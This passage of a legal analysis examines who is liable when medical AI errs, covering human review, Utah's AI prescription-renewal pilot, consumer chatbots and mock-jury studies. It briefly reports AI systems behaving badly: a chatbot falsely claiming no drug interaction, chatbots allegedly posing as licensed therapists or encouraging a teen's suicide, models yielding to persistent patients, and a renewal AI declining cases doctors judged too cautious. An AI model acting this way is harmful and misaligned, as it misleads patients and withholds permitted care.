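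The experiments support Price's view that regulators should not take a competent reviewer for granted. Still, the radiologists in the fracture study corrected the AI dozens of times, so reviewers are not useless. How much a reviewer helps seems to depend heavily on the task, which is a reason to measure the benefit for each system before relying on it.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains why this assumption is tempting. It describes the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it, without considering how the two will affect each other. The person may rubber-stamp the output or lose the skills needed to check it. It is also somewhat circular to ask people to supervise a system built to outperform them.

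When such a system fails, the person is easy to blame. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found that the automated flight controls had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about them, which left the pilots' training materials without adequate information. In product liability terms, the pilots were intermediaries whom the manufacturer had not properly warned.

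Crootof and colleagues also point out that people can be in the loop for different reasons, such as to correct errors or to give the public someone to hold accountable. A hospital might keep the radiologist's signature mainly for accountability, and a court might then assume the radiologist was there to catch errors.

Hospitals can make a similar mistake when they decide what to tell patients. Under the framework by Mello, Char and Xu, hospitals assess how much risk remains after accounting for the chance that a human will catch the AI's errors. *Consent All the Way Down* objects that the framework relies on human review even though Mello, Char and Xu concede that workload and automation bias may undermine it. A hospital that overestimates how many errors its reviewers catch could therefore conclude that patients do not need to know about the AI.

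### What the experiments cannot show in a lawsuit

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they are in ordinary practice. The physicians in Pakistan faced planted errors in half their cases, while about one in 980 of the cleared scans in the invented case hides a bleed. People who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to doubt it, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in practice. But doctors may be more careful when a patient is at risk or they could be sued, and neither was true in the experiments with invented cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

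An average also cannot establish what a particular radiologist would have seen on a particular scan, so the patient would still need expert evidence about that scan.

The research could still influence the case, and it would help the radiologist more than the developer. If most competent radiologists would have missed the same bleed after the AI cleared the scan, the patient will struggle to prove that missing it was malpractice, although signing off after ten seconds might be. The same evidence would weaken the developer's argument that a radiologist would catch most of the AI's misses.

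### Four patients or sixteen

In the invented case, suppose a radiologist independently reads every scan the AI cleared and catches 80% of its 20 misses. Four patients are then harmed. If the radiologist hurries the sign-off and catches only 20%, 16 are harmed. A patient counts as harmed here if neither the AI nor the radiologist finds the bleed in time, though few harmed patients would suffer an injury as costly as $2 million.

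Both catch rates are assumptions. The table applies measured rates to the same 20 bleeds, although the tasks differ and the comparison is rough.

| Source of the catch rate | Errors caught | Patients harmed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed: independent reading | 80% | 4 |
| Second radiologist, on brain bleeds the first one missed | 67% | 7 |
| Physicians in Pakistan, on cases with planted errors (estimate) | 62% | 8 |
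| Chanda and colleagues, all wrong AI answers | 34% | 13 |
| Morisset and colleagues, abnormalities the AI missed | 30% | 14 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 46% | 11 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 16 |
| Assumed: hurried sign-off | 20% | 16 |

The 80% looks too high, because the first radiologist in the brain-bleed study found at most 86% of all bleeds, and the ones an AI misses are probably harder to see than average. The 20% is at the bottom of the measured range but could also be too high. The physicians in the ultrasound study spent 23 seconds on a single image and caught 30% of the AI's misses, while the radiologist in the invented case has ten seconds for an entire scan.

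The hospital could argue that even with hurried sign-off, patients are better off than they were before the AI. If its radiologists, working alone, missed bleeds at the rate of the first radiologist in the brain-bleed study, they would miss about 55 of the 400 each year. With the AI and hurried sign-off, they would miss 16, as long as nobody wrongly dismisses a scan the AI has flagged. That is a good reason to buy the AI, but it does not justify the ten-second limit, because the hospital could combine the AI with a better review.

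Reading every cleared scan properly would spare 12 of the 16 patients from harm and take about 1,580 extra hours a year, or roughly 130 hours per patient spared. If the 510 scans closest to the threshold were marked and the radiologist read only those properly, the extra reading would take about 41 hours a year. Suppose the radiologist caught eight of the ten missed bleeds in the marked scans, and two of the other ten through hurried sign-off. Ten patients would then be harmed instead of 16, at about seven extra hours of reading for each patient spared.

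## Who is liable when no human reviews the output

If a radiologist reviews an AI's output, even for ten seconds, the developer can blame the radiologist for a mistake. Some medical AI now reaches patients without a clinician reviewing the individual case. Its developer must either do without the learned intermediary rule or persuade a court that someone else fills the doctor's role.

In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon distinguish AI that advises clinicians from AI that advises patients directly. When a hospital program flags a drug interaction, a clinician decides what to do before anything reaches the patient. But if a chatbot tells someone at home that two drugs are safe together, no doctor has received a warning and become responsible for acting on it, so the learned intermediary rule loses its basis. According to Etkin and Joralemon, courts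 have consistently held that the manufacturer then owes its duty directly to the patient.

A developer that loses this defence is not automatically liable. The patient still has to prove a claim, and Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled which legal theory courts will apply. The patient also cannot sue the AI itself, because no jurisdiction has made AI a full legal person, as Iong (2026) notes in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. That leaves the companies and institutions that built, deployed or maintained the AI as possible defendants.

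### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices a loss of sight. Autonomous screening systems look for this damage in photographs that staff take at an ordinary clinic, and report whether the patient should see an eye specialist. The clinic acts on the result without a specialist checking it first. The FDA authorised the first such system in 2018.

The clinic usually has a primary care doctor, whom the developer could call the learned intermediary. Channa and colleagues argue that such doctors should not be liable for a wrong result because they lack the specialist knowledge to judge it, and that the company that creates or sells the AI should be. Cestonaro, Delicati and colleagues (2023) describe this position in their review of 23 articles, *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*. The argument is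 persuasive because a warning that the system misses some damaged retinas does little to help a doctor who cannot find the damage either.

Abràmoff and colleagues propose a fuller division of liability, which Cestonaro and colleagues summarise. The creator of an autonomous AI would carry malpractice insurance and accept liability for harm when a clinic uses the system properly and "on-label", meaning for the patients and purposes that regulators authorised. The clinic would remain responsible for proper use and maintenance. Abràmoff founded a company that sells an autonomous eye-screening system, so the proposal would apply to his own company, though accepting liability may also help it win over nervous clinics.

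Under this proposal, the company would pay if the software missed obvious damage in a good photograph, and the clinic would pay if the damage was invisible because staff had not cleaned the lens. Liability would be harder to assign if the software should have rejected a blurred photograph, since both the company and the clinic could be at fault. The proposal is not law, so the patient must still prove an ordinary tort claim unless the company has promised to pay.

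The proposal is less convincing on assistive AI, where it would leave the physician fully liable. In *Lowe*, the Fourth Circuit thought a jury could hold a software company liable for a confusing screen even though a surgeon had approved the order.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a New York start-up, has built an AI system to renew prescriptions for people in Utah with chronic conditions. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

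The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

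The patient first proves their identity, and the system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can send a straightforward renewal to a local pharmacy, while requests that need more attention go to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. A doctor stands between the AI and every patient only in the first phase. A doctor who looks at a renewal the next day might still be able to phone the patient, but reviewing a monthly sample mostly helps future patients.

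The drug list includes apixaban, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends on age, weight and kidney function. If a patient on the full dose becomes old enough to meet the criteria for half of it, renewing the old prescription would be a mistake. The AI cannot change the dose, so it must detect the problem and refer the renewal to a doctor. If it fails to, a doctor could catch the error in phase one but would probably never see that renewal in phase three.

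The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time.

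These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has started an independent review. If the 97% figure held in phase three, about 30 of every 1,000 renewals would go out that neither doctor would have approved on the information the AI had gathered. A 10% sample would include about three of those. Many of the 30 might be harmless, since a request for more information does not mean the drug was wrong. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

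In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for phase one, but the pilot is designed to move beyond that phase.

### Who would pay for a bad renewal

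Utah's waiver protects Doctronic from some action by the state's licensing division, but under the agreement, anyone the AI harms keeps every legal remedy they would otherwise have. Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI, according to company officials cited in Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The policy is meant to hold the AI to a standard comparable to a human clinician's.

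Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient can collect, but the patient must first establish that Doctronic is liable. The company's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, as the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello notes in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* lists updates to the terms "to clarify liability" among the state's improvements to the pilot. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says courts have not worked out the liability questions, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

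Doctronic would have trouble using the learned intermediary rule even in phase one. The rule assumes that the doctor is independent of the manufacturer, but Doctronic supplies both the AI and the reviewing doctors. A patient could reasonably describe the company as a healthcare provider that made a mistake, and sue it on that basis.

The agreement also weakens the argument from *Dearinger* that courts can presume independent judgment because doctors face discipline for negligence. Utah has agreed not to enforce several of its professional conduct rules against a Doctronic provider who relies on the AI only by being the "named prescriber" and does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. A court should be reluctant to presume that such a provider exercised independent judgment.

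In October 2026, Utah added three more pilots, including one for initial prescriptions of acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Before a renewal, a human prescriber has matched the drug to the patient at least once, but nobody has done so if an AI issues the first prescription and no doctor reviews it.

### Consumer chatbots and disclaimers

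Etkin and Joralemon describe a 2024 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid with verapamil, a heart and blood pressure medicine. ChatGPT reported no interaction. But Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, so taking them together can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Newer models may well answer correctly, but the legal problem is the same whenever a chatbot gets such a question wrong.

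Companies often state that a consumer chatbot is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. This disclaimer can help the company. It is evidence of the product's intended use, which affects whether the FDA regulates the product as a medical device. It makes a fraud claim harder, because the patient must explain why it was reasonable to rely on the answers after the company said not to. The company can also cite it to argue that the patient was partly at fault.

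The disclaimer is weaker as a warning, because once the company owes its duty to the patient, it has to explain to an ordinary person what could go wrong. A patient who reads "Not intended for diagnosis" does not learn that the chatbot may miss a dangerous drug interaction. A patient who asks whether two prescribed medicines are safe together may not think this counts as diagnosis or treatment.

A disclaimer is also a poor defence to a claim that the product was defective. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)*, contractual disclaimers do not bar an otherwise valid product claim for injury to a person. Etkin and Joralemon point out that the court in *Garcia* treated a chatbot app as a product for design claims despite the company's terms of service.

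Companies also cannot easily claim that medical use was unexpected. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users (roughly 170 people) had changed their medication because of what it told them. Marketing can further weaken a disclaimer. Health Affairs (2026) reports that Doctronic markets itself as an AI doctor, which would be hard to reconcile with a disclaimer telling patients not to rely on its medical judgment.

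The best-known suit against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns a suicide rather than medical advice. Adam Raine's parents filed it in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the 16-year-old's suicide. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help patients who received bad medical advice, but it might not be enough. *Garcia* excluded claims about the ideas an app expresses, and that exclusion seems to cover a wrong answer about verapamil. A patient would have a stronger claim against the design, for example that the chatbot should have checked a drug-interaction database before answering.

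In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general filed a lawsuit alleging that some Character.AI chatbots called themselves licensed mental health professionals while giving minors advice. A disclaimer would be especially unconvincing if the chatbot had claimed to hold a licence.

The company might still try to shift responsibility to the patient's regular doctor, but that doctor probably never saw the chatbot's answer. Etkin and Joralemon suggest that malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask whether patients have consulted an AI about their medicines. A doctor who fails to ask could then share liability, but would not become a learned intermediary, because the company neither warned the doctor nor sent the advice through them.

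### Whether an AI can be the learned intermediary

Drug makers have a different question. If an AI takes over the doctor's work, can the manufacturer discharge its duty by warning the AI?

The problem could arise with ordinary renewals. If an AI had been renewing Maxine Cornish's prescription for Aralen, a new warning about the drug would have helped her only if it reached the AI. Utah's drug list includes hydroxychloroquine, a close relative of Aralen that can also damage the retina.

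Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could itself be a learned intermediary. The law firm defends companies in product liability cases, and its clients would benefit from that result. The firm argues that the doctrine assumes doctors know more about prescription drugs than consumers do, and that the same reasoning applies to doctors assisted by AI and potentially to AI acting alone. It also says manufacturers may need to supply warnings in formats that AI systems can use.

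Some of the reasons for the doctrine do apply to an AI. An AI can take in every drug's warnings and any updates to them, unlike the doctor in *Motus*, who never read the leaflet. It can explain side effects for as long as the patient wants, while Robert Larkin's doctor said there was no time to go through them all. A system like Doctronic's also controls access to the drug, because the patient cannot get the renewal until the system approves it.

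An AI fits the role of intermediary less well when it comes to knowing the patient. It can review a medical record and ask good questions, but it depends on the patient's answers and cannot perform an examination. A general chatbot may have no record and no control over what the patient takes. Etkin and Joralemon also warn that language models tend to go along with illogical requests even when they have the knowledge to reject them. An AI that gives in to a persistent patient is not exercising the independent judgment that courts expect of an intermediary.

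The strongest objection to treating a warning to the software as sufficient is that the manufacturer's duty would end without anyone else having taken it on. A patient whose doctor received the manufacturer's warning can still sue the doctor. But Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that wants Utah's pilot suspended, points out that no software holds a medical licence or assumes professional ethical duties.

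A company that runs the AI could take on the role of intermediary. It could agree to receive drug warnings, accept a clinician's duty to each patient and carry insurance. The Texas bottle-cap case offers some support, because its general rule depends on whether the intermediary was trained, warned and able to pass the warning on, not on whether it held a medical licence. But a court would still have to decide whether the company counts as one of the healthcare providers in section 6(d)(1). Until courts or legislators settle that, a cautious drug maker should also warn patients directly.

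Causation might be easier to prove with an AI intermediary. Experts could add the missing warning, run the same case again and see whether the recommendation changes, instead of relying on a doctor's testimony. They would need the original version of the system and a record of the conversation, and would have to repeat the test many times because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

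### AI systems that check other AI systems

Developers can also replace the human reviewer with more software. Doctronic's safety plan includes an "LLM as a judge", a language model that automatically reviews all patient interactions for quality and safety. Such a checker has advantages over a hurried radiologist because it can examine every case in full and does not get tired.

An automated checker is a poor candidate for a learned intermediary because it has no licence and owes the patient no professional duty. When the developer supplies the checker, it is part of the same product, so a warning to it does not reach anyone outside the company. If another company supplies it, the patient may have an additional defendant, but there is still no clinician to whom the developer could have passed its duty to warn.

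An automated checker could matter much more to a design claim. A developer could cite the checker as a reason the whole system is reasonably safe. If the system had no checker, a patient could argue that the developer failed to use a safer design that included one. In either case, the important evidence is how many errors such a checker catches.

How much a second AI helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. In the invented case, 16 of the AI's 20 missed bleeds are thin and four are not. Suppose the hospital adds a second AI with the same error rates. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first AI's, it will miss about 16% of the 16 thin bleeds and almost none of the others, so about three patients will be harmed. If it was trained on similar scans and misses the same thin bleeds, 16 will be harmed, as many as with the hurried radiologist. A developer that calls its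 checker independent should therefore have to show results on the cases the first system got wrong.

### The missed bleed without a radiologist

If the hospital has no second AI and stops asking the radiologist to sign cleared scans, it saves about 54 hours a year, but all 20 patients with missed bleeds are harmed instead of 16. The hurried sign-off had therefore been sparing one patient for about every 14 hours of work. That is little time for the harm it prevented, even though the sign-off was too weak to count as real review.

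The radiologist never saw the scan, so the patient with the $2 million injury can no longer sue the radiologist, and the developer cannot blame the radiologist. The developer would probably blame the emergency doctor who ordered the scan and received the result. That doctor knew the patient's symptoms and could have asked for a human reading, so the doctor's role is the developer's best remaining argument for applying the learned intermediary rule.

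The argument depends on what the doctor knew. If the report stated that only an AI had read the scan and that the AI often misses thin bleeds, a doctor who was worried about the patient had good reason to ask for further checks. If the report said only "no bleed", the doctor may have assumed that a radiologist had read the scan. Even an emergency doctor who knew the AI's limits may be unable to find a thin bleed on the scan, much as a primary care doctor may be unable to judge a photograph of the retina.

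If the court rejects the emergency doctor as an intermediary, the developer may owe the patient a direct warning, but someone with a possible brain bleed can rarely act on one. The patient would do better to argue that the developer should have warned the hospital, or to rely on the design claim. That claim is stronger without a radiologist's review, because the developer can't argue that a radiologist would have caught most of the bleeds the more cautious setting would have flagged.

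Much then depends on who decided to remove the radiologist. If the developer sold the system for autonomous use, it should expect to defend the 5% miss rate as the final result for patients. Abràmoff and colleagues propose that it also accept liability for the missed bleed. If the developer sold the system only as an aid to radiologists and the hospital ignored that limit, the developer can argue that the hospital misused the product, unless the developer knew about the misuse and kept supplying the system.

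Without a human reviewer, the hospital would be the more obvious defendant. Iong describes a theory under which a hospital's duty to provide safe care cannot be delegated to a machine, however autonomous. Hospitals are already resisting that position. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

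## How damages are divided among clinician, hospital and developer

Several parties may be at fault for one missed bleed. The radiologist may have signed the report too quickly, the hospital may have allowed too little time, and the developer may have set the AI's threshold carelessly. A jury that blames more than one of them usually assigns each a percentage of the fault, a step called apportionment. State law then determines how much the patient can collect from each, and a contract between the hospital and the developer can change who finally pays.

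Real cases offer little guidance so far. KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) reports that Richard Anderson, head of the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026. Predictions therefore rely on older malpractice law and on experiments with mock jurors.

### When following or overruling an AI is negligent

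The *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) illustrates existing law with the example of a doctor choosing between two migraine drugs. "Oldrug" is the standard treatment, and "Newdrug" is unusual and can have severe side effects. If the doctor prescribes Oldrug and the patient does badly, the doctor will typically not be liable, even if an AI had correctly recommended Newdrug. If the doctor prescribes Newdrug and it harms the patient, the doctor probably will be liable, even if the AI recommended it.

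On this analysis, the AI's advice hardly affects liability, and doctors are safest using the AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from bad advice but wastes good advice that departs from standard care.

The position could change, because the standard of care depends largely on what competent doctors do. According to the handbook, the law will probably protect doctors who follow AI before it penalises those who ignore it. Many courts protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession. That rule could soon cover doctors who adopt AI advice early, and later those who still work without it.

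Ordinary people already seem to give AI advice more weight than the traditional analysis does. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a doctor chose her chemotherapy dose. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

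In the newer experiment, 1,202 US adults gave an average score of 5.45 to the doctor who accepted the AI's recommendation of a standard dose, and 4.74 to the doctor who rejected it and used a nonstandard dose. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the doctor who accepted scored 5.16 and the doctor who rejected it scored 5.03, which is no meaningful difference. Under the traditional analysis, the doctor who rejected the recommendation and kept to the standard dose should have scored clearly higher. The AI's recommendation seems to have offset the departure from standard care.

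Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they also rated rejecting standard advice lower than accepting it. Both experiments used a single scenario about one cancer. In a real trial, experts would tell the jury what standard care required, and most malpractice cases end before a jury decides them.

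In the invented case, the AI's "no bleed" result does not excuse the radiologist's ten-second sign-off unless relying on such results has become standard practice. The radiologist could argue that courts consider available resources and that the hospital allowed only ten seconds. The patient would reply that the radiologist did not have to sign off on an unread scan. If many hospitals adopted the same limit, the practice would be no safer, but it would begin to look normal, which would strengthen the radiologist's defence.

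### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied missed findings directly in an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They asked 652 people to consider a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 others to consider one over a missed lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

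| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) concentrates on cases in which the AI flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed. Compared with having no AI, the flag raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 13 or 14 in the cancer case. When the AI missed the abnormality too, the share changed little. It fell from 56.3% to 50% in the bleed case, but that could easily be chance, since each group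 had only about 130 people.

Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, though much more in the bleed case than in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein explains that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect" until they see its error rates. This explanation fits the result for false alarms, because a radiologist has good reason to dismiss a flag when half of the AI's flags are wrong.

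It fits the other error rate less well. Participants who read that the AI had also missed the bleed already knew the AI could fail. Learning that only 1% of its all-clear results are wrong may instead have persuaded them that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

Jurors may also be harsh for a reason that has little to do with AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits against radiologists, on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and jurors can see it themselves. An AI flag is even stronger evidence because it shows that the bleed was detectable before anyone knew the patient's outcome. A second radiologist's warning might have had the same effect, but none of the five versions included one.

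In March 2026, the same research group published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, on how the radiologist had worked. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the story used, in which the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

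Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, in a study of 282 participants, nearly 75% of those who read that the radiologist reviewed the scan once found against the radiologist, compared with 53% of those who read that the radiologist reviewed it twice. The radiologist reached the same wrong answer in both versions, so the difference came from how the radiologist reached it. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that reading everything twice takes longer, and said each practice would have to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

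The invented case matches the versions in which the AI also missed the bleed. Taken at face value, those results suggest that the radiologist would lose about half the time, or about a third of the time if the jury heard how rarely the AI's all-clear results are wrong. At this hospital, about 0.1% of all-clear results (one in 980) are wrong, a tenth of the rate participants heard. But the patient's lawyer could accurately tell the jury that the same AI misses one bleed in 20 and, on the assumption used earlier, 16% of thin ones.

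The ten-second limit makes the comparison less reliable. If jurors favor a radiologist who reads a scan twice, they will probably be harsher on one who only glanced at it. They might also blame the hospital for setting the limit, but the experiments could not measure that because participants judged only the radiologist.

### Whether clinicians become a "moral crumple zone"

Shefali Patil and colleagues argued in a 2025 brief in *JAMA Health Forum* that people see the human operator as controlling the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" (quoted in Bettelheim). They also noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

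The brief is mainly concerned that physicians must somehow know when to trust an AI and when to overrule it. In McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), Patil's co-researcher Christopher Myers compares this to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying them. The brief recommends that hospitals help physicians learn when to rely on the tools.

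In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes this pattern, in which people take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. A company may create one deliberately, but it can also arise by accident.

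One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the indirect reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

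Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed human error. A presidential commission later described wider problems at the plant but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that focusing on them drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had not fixed a recurring pipe problem.

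The mock-jury results support this idea less than they first appear to. The verdicts were harshest when the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality, so the radiologist was being blamed for their own mistake rather than for a failure of the AI. When the AI also missed the abnormality, which is a closer test of the idea, participants were no harsher than when no AI was involved.

They were not clearly more lenient either. Half still sided with the patient in the bleed case, although the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. But they answered only a yes-or-no question about the radiologist, so we cannot tell whether they would have put some of the blame on the developer or the hospital, given the chance. The chemotherapy experiment also fits the theory poorly, because participants judged a doctor who followed the AI at least as favourably as one who overruled it.

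Lawsuits may push blame towards clinicians even if jurors do not. Richard Anderson points out in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that lawyers are used to suing doctors and hospitals, but courts have almost no precedents for cases where an AI is at fault. A licence can have a similar effect, as in *Sampson*, where the contract left patient-care decisions to the clinic.

The ten-second radiologist fits Elish's description better than anyone in the experiments. The AI failed, and the radiologist had little real chance to catch the error. They could have refused to work under the limit or set doubtful scans aside, which is a reason to assign them some of the fault. But assigning them most of it would be hard to justify if the hospital imposed the limit and penalised anyone who exceeded it.

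### When the hospital is liable

A hospital can be liable for its own negligence or for the negligence of people who work for it. An employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit while doing their jobs, a rule called *respondeat superior*. Most nurses are hospital employees, but many doctors are independent contractors, and the rule does not normally cover them.

The radiologist in the invented case is a contractor, so the patient would need another way to hold the hospital liable. If the hospital controls a contractor's work closely enough, a court may treat the contractor as an employee. The ten-second limit would be good evidence of control, because the hospital decided how long the radiologist could spend on each scan.

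The patient could also argue apparent authority. The *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* explains that, under the version Minnesota's Supreme Court adopted, the hospital must have presented the doctor as acting on its behalf and the patient must have relied on that. Some courts might also require proof that the patient would have refused care from a contractor, which almost no emergency patient could provide, but the trend is against requiring it. Someone who arrives with a possible brain bleed does not choose the radiologist and will probably assume that the hospital provides one.

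This argument could still work if the AI acted alone. Schweikart suggested that a hospital cannot be held responsible for a fully autonomous AI because the AI is outside its control. The handbook responds that apparent authority does not depend on control, though it describes holding a hospital responsible for an AI's own wrongdoing as speculative.

A hospital might itself be negligent in choosing an AI system. Hospitals must take reasonable care to check that doctors are competent before letting them practise, and must review them periodically. A patient could argue that a hospital should likewise check an AI's past errors, its certification and how it will fit into the staff's work. But courts may find it strange to treat buying software like hiring a doctor.

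Courts could instead ask whether the hospital evaluated a product carefully. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective artificial jaw joint that the treating doctor had selected. It left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implant's safety. The judges worried that hospitals might spend a lot of money repeating the FDA's work with much less data.

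The handbook predicts the same difficulty with AI, since hospitals often lack the expertise to evaluate it and the FDA has not reviewed many of the systems. But the lack of FDA review also supports the patient's case, because a hospital that tested an unreviewed system would not be repeating anyone's work. The hospital in the invented case could compare the AI's results with a sample of full readings without understanding how the software works.

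Courts are more reluctant to require hospitals to supervise doctors' individual treatment decisions as they are made, except when the error is blatant. The patient can challenge the ten-second limit without relying on such a duty, because the hospital set the limit in advance for every cleared scan. A proper reading takes about five minutes, so the patient could argue that an ordinarily careful hospital would have allowed more time or stopped presenting the signature as a review.

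*Malfunction, Malpractice?*, a discussion of AI injuries from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, notes that hospitals also often decide to use an algorithm without the clinician's knowledge. A clinician who does not know that an AI has sorted the scans can hardly check for its errors, so most of the fault for a poor review should lie with the hospital.

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI reports that tools with a person in the loop may be more likely to make hospitals and clinicians liable, because a lawyer can connect the error to how the person used the tool. An opaque AI that performs badly may lead to fewer lawsuits, since it is hard to prove that it caused the harm. Michelle Mello advises hospitals to monitor the riskiest tools most closely and to record exactly which version of a model they used. The hospital in the invented case would need that record to show that the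 developer's software, and not a local setting, had cleared the scan.

### Several liability and joint and several liability

Suppose the patient sues all three, and the court rejects the argument that the hospital is liable for the radiologist's fault. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the radiologist, 15% on the hospital and 25% on the developer. On damages of $2 million, their shares are $1.2 million, $0.3 million and $0.5 million. If all three can pay, the patient collects the full $2 million.

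But the radiologist may have only $1 million in insurance and savings to cover a $1.2 million share. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the hospital and developer don't cover the remaining $0.2 million. The patient collects $1 million from the radiologist, $0.3 million from the hospital and $0.5 million from the developer, or $1.8 million in total.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the whole $2 million from any of the three defendants. A defendant that pays more than its share can then try to recover the excess from the others. The patient therefore collects $2 million, and the hospital and the developer must cover the $200,000 missing from the radiologist's share. If they divide that shortfall in proportion to their own fault, the hospital pays $375,000 in total and the developer $625,000.

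Each rule can be unfair to someone. Several liability makes an injured patient bear the loss when one wrongdoer cannot pay. Joint and several liability can make a company that was 25% at fault pay almost all the damages because it has the most money.

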